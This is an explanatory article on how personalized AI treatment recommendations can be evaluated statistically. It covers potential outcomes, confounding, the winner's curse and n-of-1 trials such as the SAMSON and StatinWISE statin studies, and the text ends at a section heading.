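# Validating AI decisions tailored to one person when no population trial can check them

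## What it means to test a decision made for one person

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose an action for one person and revise it as new data about that person arrive. Such a system may set a patient's dose or choose when a phone prompts its owner to walk. Medical researchers normally test a treatment by giving it to many people, giving an alternative to many others, and comparing average outcomes. That method is hard to apply when no two people get the same recommendation, or when one person gets a new recommendation every week. Anyone who wants to rely on such a system then needs other evidence that its advice helps and does not simply follow chance patterns in the data.

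A woman with type 2 diabetes might inject long-acting insulin once a day and wear a sensor that records her blood sugar around the clock. Each week, a program could read the previous two weeks of data and advise her on how to adjust her dose. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes such a program and a 16-week trial of it with 30 participants. Those who used the program increased their time in a safe blood-sugar range from 54.1% to 75.3%, while those who monitored their own blood sugar went from 50.2% to 55.3%.

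Suppose in week five the program's advice is for the woman to go from 20 units of insulin to 24. The trial went well, but she cannot learn from its result whether the four extra units are a good idea. None of the participants had her readings, and by week six the advice may be different anyway.

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is supporting the development of more ambitious AI agents that would autonomously adjust heart patients' medications, diet and exercise. A supervisory AI would monitor the agents. The agency has also hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as an outside evaluator, which will have to decide what counts as evidence for such advice.

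### The outcome nobody sees

A policy is a rule that maps what an adviser knows about a person at a given moment to an action. The insulin program is a policy that takes two weeks of readings and returns a dose. The outcome is what the evaluator chooses to measure, in this case the share of the following week that the woman spends in the safe range.

Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with a treatment and Y(0) for the outcome the same person would have without it. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) traces this notation to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If the woman would spend 70% of next week in range on 24 units and 64% on 20 units, the effect of the increase for her that week is 6 percentage points.

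She will take only one of the two doses that week. Before she injects, the outcomes of both doses are what *Causal Inference* (2025) calls potential outcomes. Afterwards, only one of them happens, and no sensor can record the other. This is the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and it is why *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) describes the individual effect as inaccessible.

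She could take 20 units the following week and compare, but that week would bring other meals and perhaps a cold. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the individual effect for one person at one time. Its example is a blood pressure reading, which can jump because of a thunderstorm or a nearby car crash. An n-of-1 trial, in which one person takes the treatments repeatedly in random order, averages over such disturbances. It therefore estimates the person's average effect over many periods, which may differ from the effect in any one of them. Bynum and colleagues show that different definitions of "the effect", applied to the same person in the same study, can give effects with opposite signs.

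Most researchers settle for estimating the conditional average effect, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people who share the recorded characteristics. For the woman, this group might be everyone of her age, weight and recent blood sugar. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl distinguish decisions based on the individual effect, which concern one specific person, from decisions based on the conditional average, which concern a group of people who resemble that person. Effects that researchers label "individual" are more often than not conditional averages, according to *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE)* (2021).

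Mistaking a conditional average effect for an individual's effect can hide harm. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) describes a hypothetical drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse, with a positive effect on average. If nothing in the records distinguishes the patients it cures from those it harms, the conditional average effect is positive for every patient, including those it harms.

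Matching on more characteristics makes the comparison group more like the patient but leaves fewer people in it. Piccininni and colleagues consider the extreme case, conditioning on every lasting trait that affects the outcome, possibly down to the state of each cell in the body. The resulting average is specific to the individual for practical purposes, because no two people are likely to share all those traits. For the same reason, nobody could ever assemble the group needed to estimate it.

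The value of a policy is the average outcome that would result if everyone in the population of interest followed it. If X is the information about a person and π(X) is the action the policy picks, the value is the average of Y(π(X)), the outcome under that action. On this measure, one policy is better than another if its value is higher, even if it gives some people worse advice.

### Confounding, and what a coin toss does about it

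An evaluator can't observe how a person would have fared under a different decision, so they have to estimate it from other people or from the same person in other weeks. That estimate may be misleading because of confounding, which occurs when something that influences which treatment people get also influences how they fare. For example, doctors prescribe more insulin to patients with higher blood sugar, so large doses go together with high readings in medical records, even where the insulin is working.

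Randomization deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which treatment. A coin toss doesn't depend on how ill, motivated or rich anyone is, so the two groups are similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded. In a small trial the groups can still differ by chance, as in the insulin trial, where they began 3.9 percentage points apart.

Comparing a person's health before and after a decision is a poor way to test it. Doctors routinely put a patient on a drug and see whether things improve, but Piccininni and colleagues point out that apparent improvement can also come from placebo effects, the patient's wish to please, or the natural course of the disease. The same problem arises when a computer gives the advice. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a fully autonomous app that built a separate model for each of 141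 adults with high blood pressure and sent them lifestyle advice. After 24 weeks their blood pressure had fallen by 8.1/5.1 mmHg (the upper and lower readings), but the study had no control group. People often join such a study when their readings are unusually high, and such readings tend to drift back down. The fall was larger, 14.2/8.1 mmHg, among people who started with more severe hypertension. That may mean the app helps those people most, but drift alone would produce the same pattern.

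People's behavior can change without any help from an algorithm, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the algorithm's effect. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 13,463 Fitbit users into four groups. One group got daily motivational messages chosen by a learning algorithm, and another got no such messages. Among the 7,711 people with enough data to analyze, the algorithm's group walked about 676 more steps a day in the first month than before the study, while the group without messages walked 390 more. The algorithm's advantage over that group was 296 steps a day, less than half of what a before-and-after comparison would have shown.

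Randomization gives a trustworthy average, but it does not recover the missing outcome for any one person. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE)* stresses that the assumptions ruling out confounding are not sufficient for conclusions about an individual.

### When no trial can check the recommendation

In a 2018 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Karina Davidson and colleagues observe that clinicians have to use the average response of trial participants to guess how an individual patient will respond. With AI recommendations, there may not even be an average to start from, and the reasons differ from case to case.

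Each recommendation is unique. If a program can raise, lower or keep a dose the same each week, there are about 43 million possible dose sequences over 16 weeks (3 to the power of 16), so no trial could test each one on a group of people.

The policy also keeps changing. The Fitbit researchers retrained their model every week on the accumulated data. They finished collecting data in 2024 and published in November 2026. An app that kept retraining weekly would have gone through more than a hundred versions in the meantime.

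A disease with a dozen known patients has too few people to fill two trial groups of useful size. People with common diseases can also fall outside every trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Effect and Safety of a Novel CGM-Based Titration Algorithm*, a copy of the insulin trial's registration, shows that the researchers accepted only people whose hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was between 7% and 9%. They excluded anyone who used short-acting insulin or a pump. If the woman's A1c is 9.5%, the trial included nobody with an A1c as high as hers.

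Sometimes the experiment would be unethical. A trial requires some people to go without the treatment or take the alternative, and doctors cannot randomly withhold insulin from a patient who would die without it.

When a recommendation is unique to one person or constantly revised, researchers cannot test it on a group, but they can still run a trial of the process that generates the recommendations. Both kinds of test may be impossible if there are too few patients or if a trial would be unethical.

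### Testing the procedure instead

That process is the tailoring procedure, which includes everything that goes into producing each person's recommendations. In the insulin trial, it consisted of the glucose sensor, the algorithm with its personalized target and its safeguard against low blood sugar, and a clinical team that reviewed the doses. Each participant who used it received a different sequence of advice, but the procedure was the same for all of them, so an ordinary randomized trial was possible. Twice as many people used the algorithm as were in the comparison group. Time in the safe range rose by 21.2 percentage points with the algorithm and 5.1 without it, a difference of about 16 points.

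This is decent early evidence that the procedure has a higher value than the alternative for people like the participants. The evidence is rough because the comparison group had only about ten people, and the University of Virginia notes that confirming the result will take longer trials with more participants. The result gives the woman with her 24 units a reason to trust the source of the advice, but it doesn't show whether the advice was right for her in week five. An average gain of 16 points is compatible with some bad weeks and some badly served patients.

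The comparison group also determines what such a trial can show. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, participants in that group also wore a sensor but could not see its readings, and their weekly dose changes relied on their own blood-sugar measurements. The 16 points therefore combine the benefits of richer data and of the algorithm that used them. The treatment the researchers randomized was the advice, which a participant could receive without taking the recommended dose.

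The Fitbit trial came closer to isolating the effect of tailoring. Lee and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from a user's state (age, recent steps, past messages and so on) to one of twelve actions, each combining one of six message themes with one of two delivery times. The algorithm searched for the policy with the highest expected reward, meaning the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after a message. One comparison group got no messages, another got random messages from the same library, and a third got messages chosen by fixed rules based on a questionnaire. If tailoring matters, the algorithm should beat random messages, and in the first month it did, by 218 steps a day. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen as the main test, it led random messages by 147 steps and the fixed rules by 135, but neither difference was statistically significant. It still beat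 no messages by 210 steps. The evidence that the algorithm's messages increase steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that choosing them for each person adds a lasting benefit, though tailoring may well have an effect of 100 steps or so.

Because the model changed weekly, the trial tested the retraining process, not any single version. The algorithm also learned from everyone in its group, so one participant's data affected another's messages. Lee and colleagues warn that this dependence between participants may make the results of their exploratory analysis of effects over time seem more certain than they are.

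### Choosing a winner from noise

A procedure can look good on the data that produced its recommendations and still be worthless if it overfits. Overfitting means choosing a recommendation because of chance patterns in the data, so its apparent benefit does not recur.

This can happen without any mistake in the measurements, as in an example where treatments A and B are equally good for one person. Each outcome measurement has normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The person tries each treatment once, and the adviser recommends whichever scored higher.

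The true advantage is zero, so the difference between the two scores is pure noise. Its standard deviation is 10 × √2, or about 14.1 points, because both scores are noisy. A and B are equally likely to come out ahead, so the difference averages zero. But the adviser always reports the winner's lead, which is never negative and averages 2 × 10 / √π, or about 11.3 points. With four measurements on each treatment, the noise in each average halves and so does the expected false advantage, to about 5.6 points. Reducing it to about 1 point takes a hundred measurements on each treatment.

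Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) analyze the general problem, which statisticians call the winner's curse, in *Valuing Winners*. Each treatment's score is unbiased on its own, but the higher of the two is biased upward because a treatment is more likely to win when its noise happens to be favorable. In the example, the winner's score is on average 5.6 points too high and the loser's 5.6 points too low, which together make up the 11.3. The bias grows with the number of options. With twelve equally good treatments, as many as the Fitbit algorithm had actions, and one measurement of each, the highest score would be about 16 points too high.

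When A and B are equal, choosing either one does the patient no harm, apart from side effects or expense, but an adviser who picks a winner will wrongly believe and promise that it is better. If B is better by 5 points, A will still look better about 36% of the time with one measurement of each, and about 24% of the time with four measurements of each.

The remedy is to keep the choice fixed and measure again. The luck that made A the winner doesn't affect the new measurements, so A's expected lead the second time is zero. This is a weak check for one person, because the new difference still has a standard deviation of 14.1. But if a hundred people go through the same procedure, each with their own winner, their average lead will be around 11 points in the first round and close to zero, give or take 1.4, in the second. The average makes clear a failure that is hard to see in any one person,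 even if no two people received the same recommendation for the same reasons.

An evaluator who cannot collect new data can split the existing data, using one half to choose a treatment and the other to measure its effect. Berman and colleagues note that this removes the bias but leaves less data for each task, so the choice is worse and the estimate less precise. Swapping the halves and averaging the results recovers some of the loss. In their simulations, this worked best when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was much better than the others.

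### Why fresh data are harder to use for a policy

A prediction is easy to check on fresh data by comparing it with what happened. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain why a policy cannot be checked this way. If the policy recommends 24 units and the patient in the fresh data took 20, the record does not show what would have happened at 24. If the doses were assigned at random, the evaluator can use the patients who happened to receive the dose the policy would have recommended, weighting them properly. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's value from data collected under another. When there are many possible actions, few patients match and the estimate becomes very noisy.

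Many analysts therefore use a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on this method. To test it, they simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. Using the method, they still estimated gains of around 60%.

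Splitting the data did not solve the problem. Two models trained on separate halves have independent chance errors, but they can share systematic ones. Analysts commonly pull a model's estimates toward zero where data are scarce. If an option is harmful for a rare kind of person, both models will then underestimate the harm. The policy picks the option because of the first model's error, and the second model's estimate has the same error, so it appears to confirm the choice. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model predicts accurately, the original assignment was random, and the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. Their simulation does not mean that real refugee matching fails. After they shared the critique with the developers of one matching system, the developers produced new estimates that did not depend on a model of the missing outcomes, and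 these did establish gains.

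## Statin side effects: a randomized experiment on each patient

When the same person can take both a treatment and its alternative several times, an evaluator can observe the outcomes of each instead of modeling the missing ones. An n-of-1 trial assigns the two in random order over successive periods. This design can test a recommendation on the person who received it if the recommendation stays the same for long enough.

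Researchers have used the design to study statins, drugs that lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart disease. Many people stop taking them because of muscle pain or fatigue. The question for each person is whether the statin caused the symptoms.

### An asthma patient and his theophylline

The modern form of the design comes from McMaster University in Canada. Doctors there were treating a man whose asthma remained poorly controlled on prednisone (a steroid), theophylline and inhaled drugs, and they doubted that the theophylline was helping. In *Determining Optimal Therapy* (1986), Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues proposed a randomized trial in the individual patient instead of the usual before-and-after comparison.

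*The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017), which Guyatt co-wrote, describes how the man took theophylline for one period and a lookalike placebo for another while keeping a diary of his symptoms. He ended the trial after two such pairs of periods because the difference was obvious to him. The doctors then learned which tablets he had taken in each period and saw that he had been much worse on theophylline. He stayed better without it, even on a lower dose of steroids.

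With only two pairs, both would have favored the placebo about one time in four even if theophylline had made no difference. The evidence was still persuasive because the difference was large and the improvement lasted, although by then the man knew he was off the drug.

Repetition, random order and blinding each deal with a different source of error. Repetition helps because a single good or bad period can be luck. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026) point out in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* that people who seem to respond the first time they switch treatments often fail to respond the second time. Random order stops the doctor or patient from starting a drug when symptoms are at their worst and about to ease anyway. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, explains a common layout in which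 each pair of periods contains both treatments and a coin toss decides which comes first. Three pairs give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible orders. Blinding hides from patient and doctor which treatment is in use, so their expectations don't affect the comparison. It works for tablets, but not for much of what an AI adviser might recommend, such as a walk after dinner.

The last safeguard is a washout, which gives the previous treatment time to wear off. Researchers can leave the patient untreated between treatments, or run the treatments back to back and ignore the data from the first part of each period.

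### What the design needs

An n-of-1 trial suits a stable, chronic condition and a treatment that starts and stops working quickly. Suppose instead that a patient's pain is fading by one point a month on its own. If she takes a placebo for three months and then a useless drug for three, her drug months will look 3 points better. Pairing the months and tossing a coin to decide which month of each pair gets the drug reduces the error to 1 point per pair, and makes it as likely to favor the placebo as the drug. Over many patients these errors cancel, but one patient has only one sequence. With three pairs, there is a one-in-four chance that all of them run in the same order, which leaves the full 1-point error in her result.

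A slow treatment causes a different problem. A drug that needs six weeks to work will look useless in a trial with two-week periods.

When a treatment wears off slowly, its effect persists into the next period, which is called carryover. In simulated trials with three pairs of periods, *A Comparison of Four Methods for the Analysis of N-of-1 Trials* found that carryover of 20% made two of the four methods understate the treatment's effect by about 10%. This happens because half of the placebo periods come second in their pair, straight after the drug, and keep a fifth of its benefit, which raises the placebo average by a tenth of the effect. Piccininni and colleagues give the extreme example of a vaccine that provides lifelong immunity, after which a trial can't measure a second vaccine's effect in the same person. Statistical corrections for carryover exist, but Senn considers their assumptions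 implausible and recommends an adequate washout instead.

The recommendation also has to stay the same throughout the experiment. The woman with diabetes from the previous section could take 20 or 24 units of insulin in randomly assigned weeks and learn which dose suits her better on average. But her program revises its advice every week, so by the time she had a usable answer about 24 units, it might be recommending 28.

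### Four months of statin, four of placebo, four of nothing

Placebo-controlled trials with over 80,000 participants have found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo, yet most people who start statins stop taking them, usually because of side effects. Howard, Wood and colleagues investigated this discrepancy in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (2021), using a series of n-of-1 trials called SAMSON. They recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms and did not intend to restart, excluding anyone who had had a dangerous reaction such as muscle breakdown.

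Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year, in random order. Four contained a statin (20 mg of atorvastatin a day), four contained identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. Participants used a phone app to score their symptoms every day, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. Anyone who found a month's tablets intolerable could stop them early and carry on with the next bottle. Forty-nine people completed the year.

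The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. Taking tablets clearly made people feel worse, whichever tablets they were. Symptoms that come from expecting harm are known as the nocebo effect, and the researchers measured their share with a "nocebo ratio":

(placebo − no tablets) / (statin − no tablets) = (15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 / 8.3 ≈ 0.89

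Howard and colleagues report a ratio of 0.90, presumably because they used unrounded averages. This means about 90% of the extra symptoms that came with statin tablets also came with placebo tablets.

The empty bottles made this calculation possible. If the trial had compared only statins and placebos, similar scores could have meant that participants had the same aches whether or not they took tablets. The months with empty bottles also help to rule out carryover. If statin symptoms had lingered and raised the placebo scores, they should also have raised the scores in the months with empty bottles, which were much lower.

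The figure of 0.90 is imprecise. The 0.9-point gap between statin and placebo was not statistically significant, and its reported p-value of 0.39 implies a plausible range of roughly −1 to +3 points. The drug itself could therefore account for anywhere from none to up to a third of the extra symptoms. Participants stopped 21.6% of statin months early and 17.2% of placebo months, which could also be chance or a modest real effect. The researchers statistically estimated how bad symptoms would have been on the days after an early stop, so the averages depend partly on those estimates.

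SAMSON also undermines the test patients and doctors usually rely on, which is to stop the tablets and see if the symptoms go away. Within three days of stopping, symptom scores fell by more than half on 50% of occasions with statins and 60% with placebo. Quick relief is evidence that taking tablets caused the symptoms, but it doesn't show that the statin did.

### When the denominator is close to zero

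Howard and colleagues had originally planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each participant and average the ratios, which their patient advisers thought would be easy to understand. They assumed that everyone would feel considerably worse on statins than without tablets, so each ratio would fall between 0 and 1. But some participants had milder symptoms on statins than without tablets. The planned average came to 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −62.3 to 66.7.

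A hypothetical participant shows what went wrong. Suppose she averages 10 points without tablets, 14 on placebo and 10.5 on statins. Her ratio is 4 / 0.5 = 8. If her statin average were 9.5, one point lower on a 100-point scale, her ratio would be 4 / (−0.5) = −8. With a statin average of 10.02, her ratio would be 200, enough to raise the average over 49 people by about 4. At exactly 10, the ratio would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

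On the advice of an independent statistician, the researchers pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio. This gives the most weight to people whose symptoms rose most on statins, and very little to those whose symptoms barely rose. Changing a trial's main measure after seeing the data is normally a reason for suspicion, but the researchers published both results, and the three most important averages do not depend on the choice of ratio.

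The pooled figure of 90% is useful for the group, but it does not mean that the nocebo effect caused 90% of each person's symptoms. Participant 53 had almost no symptoms all year, despite having given up two statin regimens in the past. Participant 10 had severe symptoms all the time, with or without tablets. Participant 45 felt worse on tablets, and about equally bad on statin and placebo. Participant 22 developed extreme symptoms right away in the second and third statin months, but not in the first, and then withdrew. That could be a true reaction to the drug or a coincidence, and three statin months are too few to tell. For an individual, the differences in symptoms between statin, placebo and no-tablet months are a better guide than the ratio of those differences, provided that each difference comes with a margin of error.

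### Did the trial get people back on statins?

Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) write in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* that half of the patients were able to restart the drugs because they saw their own symptom profiles. That may be right, but SAMSON had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have restarted without it.

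There are reasons to think some would have. Twelve of the patients had already tried four or more drugs or doses before enrolling, and all of the patients had volunteered to take statins again in the trial. They also discussed their results with a doctor and a nurse, which might have persuaded some of them whatever the data showed. To isolate the effect of the testing, researchers would have to randomize some patients to an n-of-1 trial and others to usual care, as they have done for other conditions.

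*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) describes StatinWISE, a second series of n-of-1 trials. In random order, 200 people who had stopped statins or were thinking of stopping took atorvastatin for three two-month periods and placebo for three. They recorded muscle symptoms only in the last week of each period, to give the previous tablets time to wear off. Among the 151 people with enough data, symptom scores on a 10-point scale averaged 0.11 points lower on statins than on placebo, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14. Like SAMSON, this suggests that the statin itself adds little to symptoms on average. The evidence is indirect, though, because StatinWISE had no months without tablets and so cannot separate the nocebo effect from everyday aches. Eighty participants withdrew, about equally often during statin and placebo periods.

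At the end, 113 people received their own results. The researchers told 17 of them, whose symptoms had averaged at least one point higher on statins, that the drug might be contributing. Nine of these 17 (53%) planned to restart anyway, compared with 65 of the 96 (68%) who heard that statins were probably not causing their symptoms. If the personal results drove the decisions, the gap should be wide, but it is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way because one group had only 17 people. The results may have influenced some decisions, but most people in both groups planned to restart.

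Some of those 17 may also have received a false alarm. Suppose that statins had no effect on anyone and that chance gave each person's statin-placebo difference a standard deviation of one point. About 16% of people would then exceed the one-point cutoff by chance, close to the 15% who exceeded it in StatinWISE. A fixed cutoff can therefore sort people into groups even when statins affect them all the same way. Herrett and colleagues do not report how much the individual differences varied by chance, so this comparison does not prove that the 17 results were due to chance.

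### What one person's trial estimates

Piccininni and colleagues set out formally what such a trial can estimate. In their basic model, three things determine a person's outcome in period k:

Y_k = f(A_k, U, ε_k)

A_k is the treatment in that period. U stands for everything lasting about the person that affects the outcome, from age to genes. ε_k stands for passing disturbances such as a bad night or a stressful day. The trial estimates what they call the U-CATE, the average difference between the outcomes this person would have if always treated and if never treated:

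U-CATE(u) = E[Y_k(always treated) | U = u] − E[Y_k(never treated) | U = u]

E means the average over passing disturbances, and "U = u" means the lasting traits are this person's. This is the conditional average effect for a group matched on every lasting trait, the extreme case from the previous section. Here, one person's repeated periods take the place of that group.

Under this model, the average outcome in treated periods minus the average in untreated periods is an unbiased estimate of the U-CATE. The equation assumes that earlier treatments have no carryover effect and that f stays the same over time, so the person is not getting steadily better or worse. Randomizing the order doesn't make either assumption true. Piccininni and colleagues show that, when both hold, the estimate is unbiased even if the investigator simply picks a schedule in advance. An investigator can partly check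 the second assumption by comparing periods on the same treatment. If a patient gets steadily worse across four placebo months, the subtraction is unreliable. More elaborate methods can then recover the effect, but they require measurements of the variables through which the past affects later outcomes, such as the patient's earlier symptoms.

In one small experiment, the conclusion depended heavily on the statistical model. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, describes how two researchers tested on themselves whether sleeping four hours or less in a night raises blood sugar. Each of the eight periods had one test night and two recovery nights, and only one researcher collected enough data to analyze. In the first analysis, the team found a small, statistically significant increase (p = 0.023). After they adjusted the model for other influences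 on blood sugar, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66).

### How many periods one person needs

Even when the assumptions hold, chance limits what a patient can learn. If a person spends half of t periods on each treatment, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one period's result, the formula that Piccininni and colleagues give for the standard error of the estimated effect simplifies to

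standard error = 2σ / √t

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. Suppose that a SAMSON participant's monthly averages vary by chance with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented but reasonable figure). With four months on statins and four on placebo, the standard error is 2 × 8 / √8 ≈ 5.7 points and the margin of error is about 11. Even if her statin months averaged 8 points worse than her placebo months, the difference could be due to chance, though it would be as large as the gap between tablets and no tablets in the whole group. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 40 months, and reducing it to 2.5 points would take 158 months, or about 13 years.

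Averaging daily scores removes only part of the noise, because all the scores from one month share that month's flu or trouble at work. If these month-long disturbances have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and daily fluctuations have one of 15, the noise in an average of 30 daily scores is √(7.5² + 15²/30) ≈ 8 points, the figure used above. Scoring symptoms twice as often would lower it only to about 7.7, and no amount of scoring would bring it below 7.5. Konigorski and colleagues cite the same concern, that repeating a measurement within a period is no substitute for repeating the treatment.

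The patient doesn't know σ either, and has to estimate it from the same few periods. Senn analyzes simulated data on twelve asthma patients, most of whom tried two treatments in three pairs of periods. The outcome was how much air they could blow out in one second. On average, the second treatment was better by about 195 mL. The standard error for one patient was about 158 mL after one pair and 91 mL after three. If σ were known, the margin of error after three pairs would be about 180 mL. A patient who relies only on the spread of his own three differences has to use a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96, which increases the margin to roughly 390 mL, twice the average benefit. Senn therefore advises estimating the noise from all the patients together.

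Most of the apparent variation in these patients' responses is noise. Their estimated benefits ranged from 50 to 348 mL, which a doctor might take to mean that some respond well and others hardly at all. But the estimates have a standard deviation of 99 mL, and chance alone would produce about 91 mL after three pairs. A program that tailored treatment to these individual results would be overfitting, even though every result came from a properly randomized trial.

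Real trials are about this short. According to *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*, the median published n-of-1 trial has three repeated cycles, and no researchers in the studies it covers had considered in advance how precise an individual's result would be. Successive measurements on one person also tend to resemble each other (serial correlation). *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary statistical tests assume independent measurements, so they can make a chance difference look like a real effect when measurements are correlated.

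### Choosing the order of treatments

The best sequence of treatments depends on whether the question concerns the effect of a single dose or of continued use. Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, study this with a model in which each outcome depends on the current treatment and on those of the preceding periods:

Y_t = α + β₁Z_t + β₂Z_(t−1) + … + β_K Z_(t−K+1) + ε_t

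Z is 1 in a treated period and 0 otherwise, and K is the number of periods over which a treatment has an effect. The immediate effect is β₁, the effect one period later is β₂, and the effect of continuous treatment is the sum of all the βs. This model estimates carryover instead of relying on washout periods to remove it.

Among the randomly switching designs considered, a fresh coin toss in every period works best for estimating the effect at one particular delay. The analyst has to separate the effect of this week's treatment from the effect of last week's, and can do so only if the two treatments often differ, which they would not during long stretches on one treatment.

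Assigning each week's treatment by coin toss is an inefficient way to estimate the effect of continuous treatment. If a week's treatment affects the patient for five weeks, the clearest evidence comes from comparing five treated weeks in a row with five untreated weeks in a row, but with coin tosses, a given five-week stretch is fully treated only 1 time in 32. Guo and Liang calculate that regular alternating blocks should last about K − 1 + √(K − 1) periods, where K is the number of periods a treatment's effect lasts. That is 6 weeks when K is 5 and 12 weeks when K is 10. If the blocks are shorter than K, the patient never has a long enough run on either treatment, and the total effect cannot be estimated.

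Long blocks can bias the estimate when outcomes drift over time. In one simulation, Guo and Liang added an upward drift that the analysis ignored. The true total effect was 3, and the block design underestimated it by 1.26 on average, while coin tosses were off by only 0.08. The blocks always began with treatment, so treated periods tended to come earlier, when outcomes were lower. In another simulation, the treatment affected outcomes for four periods, but the analysts assumed three. Coin tosses then missed about 1 point of a total effect of 4, while the block design missed only 0.04. The choice therefore depends partly on whether ignoring a drift or underestimating how long the effect lasts seems the more likely mistake for the patient and treatment.

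SAMSON's design suited symptoms that come on quickly, because its random monthly order gave few people a long run on statins. If every order was equally likely, the chance that three given consecutive months were all statin months is 4/12 × 3/11 × 2/10, or about 1.8%. A year contains ten such stretches, so fewer than one participant in five would have taken statins for three months running. Howard and colleagues recruited only people whose symptoms had begun within two weeks of starting a statin, which they call the trial's main limitation. A patient whose muscles began to ache after half a year on the drug would need a trial with much longer periods, and repeating them often enough could take several years.

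## Blood pressure and chronic pain: does testing each person improve care?

A patient who spends months testing treatments on herself benefits only if the best treatment for her differs from the one her doctor would have picked anyway. If a drug works equally well for everyone, the average from an ordinary trial is the best guide for every patient, and her own results mostly add noise. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* likewise argues that tailoring treatment with AI can work only if treatments affect people differently and those differences are at least partly predictable.

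Even when people respond differently to treatment, testing each person may not improve their health, because the results may be too imprecise or the person may not act on them. Researchers have studied separately whether people differ and whether testing helps them. A Swedish team gave the same people several blood pressure drugs, repeating some of the drugs, to see whether the best one varied from person to person. Other teams randomly assigned people with chronic pain or an irregular heartbeat to either an n-of-1 trial or a comparison group, to see which group did better.

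### One in ten headaches, or all of them?

Apparent differences between patients are easy to find but hard to interpret. In a review of 23 studies with 6,000 patients, discussed by Senn (2019), 59% of people who took paracetamol (acetaminophen) for a headache had no pain or only mild pain two hours later, compared with 49% of those who took a placebo. A common interpretation is that the drug helped only the 10% of people who make up the difference. If so, doctors should find out who those people are.

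The same figures fit a drug that works equally well on every headache, as Senn showed in *Dont hold your breath* (2017). Suppose paracetamol shortens every headache by a quarter. A headache that would have lasted two and a half hours ends before the two-hour mark and counts as a success. A four-hour headache ends after three hours and counts as a failure, although the drug shortened it by an hour. If untreated headaches last three hours on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short ones, a few very long), 49% will end within two hours without the drug and 59% with it. Nobody can tell from the trials which explanation is right, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the drug.

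Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, also questions whether being a "responder" is a lasting trait. Genetic Literacy Project's *The problem with personalized medicine is that statistics are being misinterpreted* (2018) reproduces an example in which 71 people tried two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose, and eight only to the lower one. A larger dose should not stop a drug from working, so the most likely explanation for those eight is that a person can respond on one occasion and not on another.

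When one person tries two treatments once each, the difference between the results has three parts:

observed difference = average effect + lasting personal difference + passing noise

One comparison per person can give identical results in a population where true responses vary widely and there is no noise, and in one where everyone has the same true response but the noise is large. A second comparison can distinguish them, because each person's result will repeat in the first population, while in the other the first result doesn't help predict the second.

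Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, show how to use repeated treatment comparisons within each person to separate lasting personal variation from noise. The spread among one person's comparisons measures the noise. If people's averages vary by more than this noise can explain, the excess is lasting personal variation. Researchers can get the data from a series of n-of-1 trials that follow the same protocol, which amounts to a repeated crossover trial where each participant takes each treatment more than once.

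According to *Response heterogeneity*, which covers psychiatry and chronic pain, few researchers run such trials because they are often too long, too expensive or unethical. The effects of some treatments, such as psychotherapy, may also never wear off.

Ordinary trials give a rougher indication of how much responses to a treatment differ. If a treatment helps some people a lot and others hardly at all, outcomes should usually be more spread out among treated people than among untreated ones. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published trials, found that in most of them the spread barely changed or fell. That suggests there is less to gain from tailoring than many people assume. But this comparison can mislead, because a drug that helps the sickest people most will narrow the spread even though responses to it differ.

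### Four blood pressure drugs in the same people

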